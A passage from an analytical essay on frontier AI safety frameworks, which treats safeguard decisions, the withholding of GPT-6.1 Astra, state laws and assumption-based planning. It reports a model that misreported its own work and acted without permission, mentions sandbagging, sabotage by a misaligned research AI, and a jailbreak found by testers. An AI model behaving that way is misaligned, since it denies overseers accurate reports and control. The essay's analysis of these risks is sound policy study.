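When test results were unclear, Anthropic added safeguards early for biology, and OpenAI did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was tightening its security. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, so acting early gave Astra at least two extra weeks of stronger protection.

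Early action takes time and computing power. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in response to the July attack and the first signs about Astra, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

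Safeguards also burden users by blocking some harmless work. OpenAI tested the hacking monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on a deliberately difficult set of examples. Only 24 percent of the model's answers that the monitor flagged were high-risk, and it missed about 11 percent of the high-risk ones. Many of the people it interrupts are likely to be security staff trying to fix the same flaws that attackers would exploit.

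A company can protect its own model as a precaution when it is unsure whether the model is dangerous, but Anthropic found that this uncertainty is a weak argument for asking rivals and governments to act. Precaution is also easier at lower thresholds. Anthropic was able to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, but a company will find it much harder to stop training for months because of a danger it can't demonstrate.

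### Requiring evidence of safety

A stricter rule would require the developer to show that a model is safe. An unclear test result would then hold the model back, whereas a rule that requires evidence of danger would let it through. OpenAI has moved some way towards the stricter rule. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

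Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing only adds to that evidence. Many proposed safety cases for AI instead argue that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found no serious problem. This argument depends on the tests being reliable, so a small token budget or a model that underperforms on purpose would undermine it too.

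Feakins and colleagues propose that developers identify hazards before training and keep revising the safety case until they retire the model. This would take much more staff time, and developers might have to give up a promising design because nobody can show that it is safe. If developers treat the safety case as paperwork, they produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

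Companies would also still judge their own evidence. Anthropic's old policy had put it under pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky called this pressure "enormous", according to Gallagher, but did not believe it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. A rule that requires proof of safety would put the same people under pressure to declare the proof sufficient.

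### Outside review

Outsiders have less reason to give in to that pressure, and they sometimes find things a developer has missed. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Britain's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours manually trying to get around the model's safeguards. It found a single message that could draw forbidden hacking help from the model, though sometimes only after many attempts. OpenAI published this result and released the model anyway. The institute's role was only advisory, so it could not block the release.

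Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a disagreement like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a release. She adds that an auditor can only check a company against a standard, and companies currently write their own. A developer with a vague framework would pass easily. Her model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules that companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. She also reports that Dean Ball thinks AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. A specialist body could revise its rules faster than a legislature, but someone would first have to create it and give it authority.

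In September 2026 OpenAI backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. To do a good review, reviewers would need confidential access to unreleased models and enough computing power to give each model tens of millions of tokens per task. They would also need time, so a company would have to either delay its releases or accept a hurried review.

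Taking precautions before a danger is proven is the most practical of these remedies in the short term, because a company can do it alone and lift them if later evidence is reassuring. But it depends on the company applying precautions consistently, which OpenAI did not do in February 2026. An outside reviewer with the power to interpret the framework could have required OpenAI to treat long-range autonomy as cautiously as hacking.

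### Warnings in the frameworks themselves

OpenAI had documented the gap in its tests of autonomy ten months before the dispute. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it described its tests for biology, hacking and AI self-improvement as mature, but listed long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance separately, among subjects for which it was still developing tests. If the disputed safeguards were always meant to depend on long-range autonomy, as OpenAI says, in April 2025 it adopted a rule whose trigger it knew it could not yet measure properly.

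The evidence from 2023 is less specific. Anthropic's safety margin shows that it expected its tests to be imprecise, but not that it expected models to pass them and still leave it unclear whether a danger line had been crossed. Britain's institute published its first results on test budgets in March 2026, too late to inform any of these frameworks.

A planner using ABP would have classed the assumption about tests as load-bearing, since a framework doesn't require the company to act without a usable result. It was vulnerable because models were improving quickly, and a test that was hard one year might be easy the next. A suitable signpost would have been the first model to pass every quick test for a threshold. The hedge was to write down in advance what would happen then. For example, the framework could have required the company to treat a model as having a dangerous ability if the company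 could not rule that ability out within 30 days. This rule would have been easy to write in April 2025, and it would have covered long-range autonomy as well as hacking.

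## Assumptions that held

A list of failures can't show how often safety plans fail, because it leaves out the times when a company or government did what others were counting on. Four such cases could plausibly have gone the other way. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on one model and restricted access to another, and OpenAI shelved a model that was almost ready. Over roughly the same period, legislators made parts of the companies' voluntary safety frameworks legally binding.

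### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Relying on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2025 meant assuming that the company would apply its ASL-3 safeguards once a model might need them. It applied them that May, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. But Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

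The policy's wording made it harder to delay the stronger standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, that standard applied if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some improvement on the weapons tests, Anthropic also decided after that release to build the safeguards for its next top model, whether or not they proved necessary. Assumption-based planning would classify the improvement as a signpost and the early work as a hedge.

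The classifiers that screen requests and answers added what Anthropic called "moderate" computing costs and blocked some harmless questions. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve each employee request for access to the model's weights. The policy expected 5 to 10 percent of staff to work on security, and Anthropic only just met this with 5.2 percent, counting "security-adjacent" roles. In February 2026 Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but warned that the cost of higher levels might not be.

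The burden was manageable partly because the aims were modest. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The security standard did not cover attacks by state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or by employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic made the decision alone. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time, noted that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. Outsiders can check the classifiers by attacking them, and Anthropic pays invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. That programme and other tests had already found a few possible ones. The security controls are much harder to check. Anthropic wrote that outside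 auditors had suggested important improvements but did not say what they were.

Anthropic was less successful with a related promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Nine months after activating ASL-3, it still called its higher levels "largely undefined".

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the first to get access, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own products.

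The assumption that held was the general one that a leading developer would give up sales of its best model if a wide release looked dangerous. It held, but not because of a written rule. Anthropic says in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that the decision against a wide release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Hacking was not among the four dangerous abilities in the new version of the policy, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks the policy covers to be low, so someone who had read only the policy would have expected a normal release.

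The lost revenue is hard to estimate, but the restriction was short. By June Anthropic had released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as the same model, except that Fable 5, the version for general use, does not respond to prompts about subjects such as security, biology and chemistry. So Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, during which some of the world's largest technology companies had access to its most advanced model. Anthropic also gained a reputation for restraint shortly before it listed on the stock market.

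Outsiders could easily confirm that access to Claude Mythos Preview was restricted. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) states that only organisations on an approved list could use the model through Amazon's cloud service. It was harder to confirm that the model was dangerous, though Anthropic gave it to outside testers, including government bodies. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me", and relayed Anthropic's claim that the software industry needed time to prepare.

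### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The decision fit the assumption that a company would act on bad safety results even when a model was otherwise an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a copy of the Journal's report).

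OpenAI gave up a major launch the day before its annual conference for software developers, whose business it was competing with Anthropic to win. But Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI published a safety report for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than OpenAI had planned. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, which fits these facts better than "scrapping".

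OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. Few customers want a model that misreports its own work, and releasing a model with known faults that week would have been embarrassing. Altman had just called for the industry to slow down, AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

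Jain attributed the decision to the company. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and the Foundation's safety committee oversees them, but it is unclear whether the committee took part in this one. Outsiders can see that the model was not released, but they cannot test it, and the news reports give no figures for how badly it performed.

The successor makes it harder to tell what OpenAI's standard is. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may be much milder, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark.

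### Voluntary frameworks become law

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that policies like its own would shape legislation, and this partly came true. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to write down how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice has a similar provision, but developers can choose whether to use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

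Legislators made these decisions, and the burden on the leading companies was small because they already had frameworks. The laws do not require anyone to pause, and their compute thresholds leave out some very capable models. They mainly stop companies from quietly ceasing to publish at all. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, California law still required it to publish a framework.

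Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. Separate documents let readers see which practices OpenAI considers legally required, but a company could also use them to argue that only the narrower one binds it.

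Anyone can read the published frameworks, but it is much harder to find out whether a company follows them. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, has produced no public ruling.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, two months before California's legislature passed SB 53, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California was still applying SB 53 in 2026.

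By December 2026, the proposals in Congress had become less threatening to strict state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

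Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A bill that Trump would sign might be less generous to the states, so the duties in state law, which have survived so far, could still be lost.

### Why these assumptions held

Four explanations seem plausible, and most of the cases fit more than one. The failures described earlier help to test them.

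| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the commitment was cheap | The ASL-3 safeguards and the transparency laws | Google's model card was cheap to write, but came 22 days late |
| The company controlled the outcome | All three company decisions | OpenAI controlled the chips it refused its superalignment team |
| The law required it | Publication of frameworks under SB 53 | No law required the Mythos restriction, and Biden's order had legal force but lasted less than 15 months |
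| The company stood to gain | The Mythos restriction and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI gained recruits and goodwill from the superalignment pledge, then refused the compute |

Control explains the least about which assumptions held, because a company that controls the outcome can still break its promise. Legal force matters more when it is hard to remove, which is why SB 53 has outlasted an executive order that a president could cancel alone.

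The size of a company's sacrifice explains these cases better if it includes how long the sacrifice lasts. Anthropic could sell Opus 4 while the safeguards were running, and the Mythos restriction and the Astra delay each lasted weeks or a couple of months. But the superalignment pledge covered four years, and a pause under Anthropic's old policy might have been indefinite. The size of the sacrifice cannot explain why Google would not hold back Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks in 2025 when OpenAI accepted a similar delay in 2026. Outside pressure is the most likely explanation, since OpenAI was facing lawsuits and public anger over the Hugging Face attack.

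The timing of the credit may also matter. OpenAI received much of the credit for its superalignment pledge on the day of the announcement, before it had supplied any compute. Anthropic received credit for restricting Mythos, and OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, only when they acted. This explanation fits the ASL-3 safeguards less well, because Anthropic had promised them, and been praised for it, well before 2025.

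These four cases were chosen because they turned out well, so they cannot show how often such assumptions hold. Counting news reports would not help much either, because kept promises seldom make news and a company may never disclose a model it decided not to build. A fair estimate would require listing commitments in advance and recording every outcome.

The cases show that a vulnerable assumption can still hold. In early 2025 a careful planner could have cited Anthropic's 2024 escape clause as a reason to doubt that the company would apply ASL-3 in time. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the same planner would have had reason to doubt that OpenAI would hold back a model on safety grounds. Both doubts were reasonable, but both companies did what the planner doubted they would do. Whether such a warning counts as a false alarm depends on how the planner responded to it. Arranging outside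 tests of Opus 4 would have been useful even though Anthropic kept its word, while abandoning a plan that relied on the safeguards would have been a mistake.

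## Whether assumption-based planning would have helped

Public documents were enough to find most of the assumptions that failed in these cases. That does not mean that assumption-based planning (ABP) would have prevented the failures or made them less costly. For that, four things had to be true:

1. Planners could have found the assumption while the plan still depended on it.
2. They could have seen that it was weak without knowing the outcome.
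3. They had a useful response.
4. Someone in a position to act would have done so.

### Finding the assumptions

The assumption that OpenAI's researchers would get their compute is easy to find in the 2023 announcement if you already know that they never got it. A plan whose outcome is still unknown is a fairer test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plan and explains what follows from each.

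| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach, in which AI learns from growing amounts of data and compute | Google DeepMind works on safety methods that fit today's training |
| AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people | People cannot supervise it alone, so other AI systems must help |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030 | The company favours methods it could apply at short notice |
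| AI may speed up AI research, including work on its own successors | AI may have to do more of the safety work |
| General abilities will not jump suddenly unless compute or research effort does | The company can test its methods step by step and correct them |

If AI stopped improving at human level or arrived late, the company would mostly have over-prepared. The plan depends more clearly on its assumptions about the current approach and about sudden jumps. Shah and colleagues write that if a new approach replaced the current one, they would have to fundamentally rethink their plan. If the current approach merely stopped producing progress, the plan would fail "relatively gracefully", because the dangerous systems would be less likely to appear.

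Writing the assumptions down was useful in itself. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, who worked mainly on this part of the paper, told Filan that some of the assumptions had been implicit in the team's research. Writing them down led him to ask what evidence supported them and when the team would have to abandon them.

However, none of the five concerns how Google will behave. In *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Michael Dickens listed eight conditions that the same plan depends on and said there were many more. One is that Google will use enough of its compute for alignment research instead of something more profitable. A very similar assumption failed for OpenAI's superalignment team, whose announcement had also warned only about technical problems. Dickens wrote after the team's experience had become public, which made the condition easier to think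 of.

Albanie said that if AI research accelerates, Google will have to repeat its safety checks at shorter and shorter intervals, and that if it cannot keep up, "the system would have to stop". The plan therefore also depends on Google being willing to stop. Anthropic decided in 2026 that it could not promise to stop alone.

Planners can find a plan's key assumptions, but they seem better at finding technical ones than at doubting their employer. Assumption-based planning partly addresses this by showing the list of assumptions to fresh readers.

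### Hindsight and long lists

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, often without noticing. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Using only evidence from before each failure reduces the bias but does not remove it, because knowing the outcome still affects which evidence looks important. In July 2023, for example, few readers would have thought it odd that a corporate announcement gave no quarterly schedule for compute.

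The best evidence that assumption-based planning would have helped is that people identified weaknesses in advance. Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI executive order more than a year before he did so. Heim and Koessler described how compute thresholds would drift, and Anthropic's 2024 escape clause covered the possibility that rivals might not follow its lead. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's compute pledge because it consists mostly of what the company left out.

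ABP would also have flagged many assumptions that never failed. It flags an assumption if a plausible event could make it fail, and in AI almost any assumption has a plausible way to fail within three years. Dewar and colleagues recommend starting with too many assumptions rather than too few. If the list becomes unmanageable, planners can rank the assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing. The Army 21 team identified 23 assumptions and developed detailed scenarios for four.

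Ranking by risk can discard the item that matters, such as the disappearance of the Soviet threat. Suppose that in 2023 a planner at OpenAI had rated the importance of the promised compute at 8 out of 10, with a 25 percent chance that it would not arrive. Multiplying the two gives a risk score of 2. If the planner had rated the training methods at 10 out of 10, with a 50 percent chance that they would fail, the methods would score 5, and the compute might drop off the list.

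The 1993 report offers a partial solution by comparing each risk with the effort needed to work out a response. If planning for missing compute takes one week and planning for failed training methods takes 20, the planning time per unit of risk is 0.5 weeks for compute and 4 weeks for training methods, so compute now comes first. This is a good rule for AI companies, because planners who cannot predict which assumption will fail can still prepare for several failures with little effort.

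### Whether a response was available

Identifying a weak assumption helps little if planners can't act on it. Biden's staff may have had no better option than an executive order, and OpenAI's directors could not openly prepare to dismiss Altman without alerting him.

Competition creates a more general problem. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that companies struggle to make and verify credible safety commitments, which gives everyone a further reason to cut corners (quoted in Fortune, 2024). A company that correctly doubts its rivals' commitments cannot solve this by planning better. Brundage thought regulation could help, but governments would have to enact it.

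A response can still be useful even if it doesn't save the original plan. A schedule would not have forced OpenAI to hand over the chips, but with one the superalignment researchers could have learned within months that they needed another plan. California could have adopted an automatic annual cut in its compute threshold without knowing how fast algorithms would improve, if legislators had been willing to vote for it. Unwillingness to act was the main obstacle in several of these cases.

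### Reasons to keep quiet

Planners may know that an assumption is weak and still have reasons not to say so. OpenAI was using its promise of compute to recruit researchers, so a warning that the compute might never arrive would have weakened the offer. Anthropic's staff discussed replacing the pause commitment long before the company told the public. Saying openly that an assumption might fail can also make failure more likely, as Anthropic's escape clause may have done.

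Dewar and colleagues met the same problem in the Army. They call an assumption "suppressed" if planners recognise it but leave it unstated. They take no position on whether such assumptions should stay unstated, but they recommend reviewing them occasionally, in private if necessary. They also accept that politics, meaning the give and take of compromise inside and outside an institution, affects which assumptions people treat as important. If planners list assumptions without regard to politics, the list should at least show where politics had an influence and give "responsible dissenters, critics, and skeptics" a way to make their case.

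They add that politics can help dissenters as well as silence them. In the 1920s the Army's bureaucracy restricted the study of tank warfare, which continued only because some officers were politically skilled.

A private review may help planners, but it doesn't help outsiders who rely on the published plan. The 1993 report also recommends that leaders take part in any decision to shorten the list of assumptions. That is sensible in an army, but in a company it could let executives remove the assumption that they will keep their own promises.

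In May 2024 The Decoder relayed a Vox report that OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what former employees could say in public, and that anyone who broke the terms risked losing shares that could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed, but said that it had not taken back any shares. Such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and this one covered the people best placed to tell outsiders that the superalignment team was short of compute.

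In October 2026, a dispute arose over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

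Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers say in their open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

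OpenAI gave a quite different account in a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, said it had never dismissed anyone for that, and promised to announce contracts with outside safety assessors within weeks.

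The company said it generally keeps employment matters private and did not describe the additional breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He expects people to speak less freely whether or not the dismissals were justified.

If he is right, ABP will be harder to use at OpenAI. The method works best when planners show their assumptions to people outside the group, and at an AI company those people often need sensitive information. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling that information, but employees who are unsure of the limits will probably share less than the rules allow. Clear written rules on what staff may give an outside reviewer would protect the company and its employees.

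### Evidence for the method

There is little direct proof that ABP works. Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented. He offers indirect evidence that it usually uncovers at least one or two hidden assumptions in each application. He also says that planners cannot hope to find every way a plan might fail, and that ABP adds little when the world is changing slowly. He later described the method's role of testing and improving existing plans as "a relatively narrow niche".

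Dewar thinks people who develop planning methods have a duty to discuss the methods' limitations, and recalls that his was the only presentation to do so at a 1995 Air Force symposium. The 1993 report says that ABP is no panacea and that a plan is only as good as the insight and care of the people making it. It adds that following one plan over time proves nothing about the method behind it unless somebody runs a competing plan in parallel.

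Dewar and colleagues proposed judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful, and by that measure they called assumption-based planning a success. This is weak evidence that it improves plans, because planners might value a method that only makes their discussions more orderly.

Psychologists have tested a related technique, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. ABP's step for finding hedging actions also treats a possible failure as certain, though it starts from one particular assumption. The usual evidence for the premortem is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that they found people who imagined an event had definitely happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen.

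The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good. But in a 2007 article promoting the premortem, Gary Klein described the result as a 30 percent increase in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

Collins calls the research on premortems thin but describes two later experiments that are closer to real planning. In 2010 Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, though the larger drop is an improvement only if they had been too confident.

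In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams, 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel of experts scored the answers without knowing which technique each team had used. Teams that used a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that used ordinary brainstorming. They were also better at identifying problems that had surprised people in the historical case behind the exercise.

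The torpedo experiment is the stronger of the two, because the panel could compare the teams' answers with what had gone wrong. It supports the claim that imagining failure helps people find weak points, but the participants had no careers or share prices at stake. People who imagine their own failure may also prefer to blame bad luck or outsiders, in which case a company's planners would list rivals and governments before their own executives.

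### Plans with several routes

Dickens proposes relying less on any single assumption. He calls Google DeepMind's plan depth-first because it follows one path, and he argues that the whole plan fails if any of these eight conditions is false:

- AI improves fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps.
- There is enough time to develop safeguards once stronger abilities appear.
- Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
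- Tests reveal dangerous abilities where they exist.
- Google can align the AI that does alignment research, or can easily spot misalignment, or does not need that AI to be aligned.
- Google spends enough of its compute on the research.
- An AI capable of solving alignment is not itself an existential threat.
- An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment in principle.

If the eight conditions are independent and each has probability p, they all hold with probability p^8. That is 43 percent if each is 90 percent likely, and 17 percent if each is 80 percent likely. Each would have to be about 92 percent likely to give an even chance that all eight hold. The case for assumption-based planning has four conditions of its own. If they were independent and each 80 percent likely, the chance that all four hold would be only 41 percent.

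But these conditions are probably not independent. For example, a sudden jump in ability would make it less likely that Google had time to develop safeguards. When conditions tend to hold or fail together, multiplying their probabilities makes the plan look worse than it is. If each of the eight had a 90 percent chance of holding, and they always held or failed together, the chance that all of them hold would be 90 percent rather than 43 percent.

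For other conditions, meeting one may make another less likely to hold. A more capable AI researcher is more likely to solve alignment but also more likely to be dangerous. If no two of the eight conditions could fail together, their chances of failure would add up to 80 percent, leaving the plan a 20 percent chance of success. The 43 percent figure is therefore useful as a warning about long chains of conditions, but it is not an estimate of whether Google's plan will work.

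One false condition would not necessarily ruin the whole plan because, as Dickens acknowledges, it has a second line of defence. If training fails to produce an aligned model, monitoring and access controls are meant to stop the model from doing severe harm. But Shah and colleagues explain that these measures do not make the model a trustworthy researcher. It might still sabotage work on its successors in ways that are hard to detect, or not try its best. The second line of defence could therefore limit the harm one model does and still not provide a way to align the next.

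Dickens would like developers to publish breadth-first plans, in which several routes depend on different conditions. Three independent routes that each have a 50 percent chance of working give an 87.5 percent chance that at least one works. That chance falls to 50 percent if all three depend on the same condition.

Dickens considers a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher the broadest published plan. It examines four possible futures and favours one in which people build the ability to halt AI development and then use it. In his reading, this option depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. He notes, though, that the probability of all an option's conditions holding is what matters, so one condition with a 30 percent chance is worse than eight independent ones with a 90 percent chance each.

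The Biden administration had more than one route on paper, a reporting duty for developers and a testing institute, but both depended on the next president's support. Planners using ABP could miss this shared dependence because they examine most failures one at a time. They can avoid this by grouping assumptions by the events that could break them. Dewar and colleagues observe that signs of a Soviet breakup in 1985 would have weakened assumptions behind everything from nuclear deterrence to the location of bases. In late 2023, a planner who listed every federal measure that a change of president could end would have had good reason to start work on a state law.
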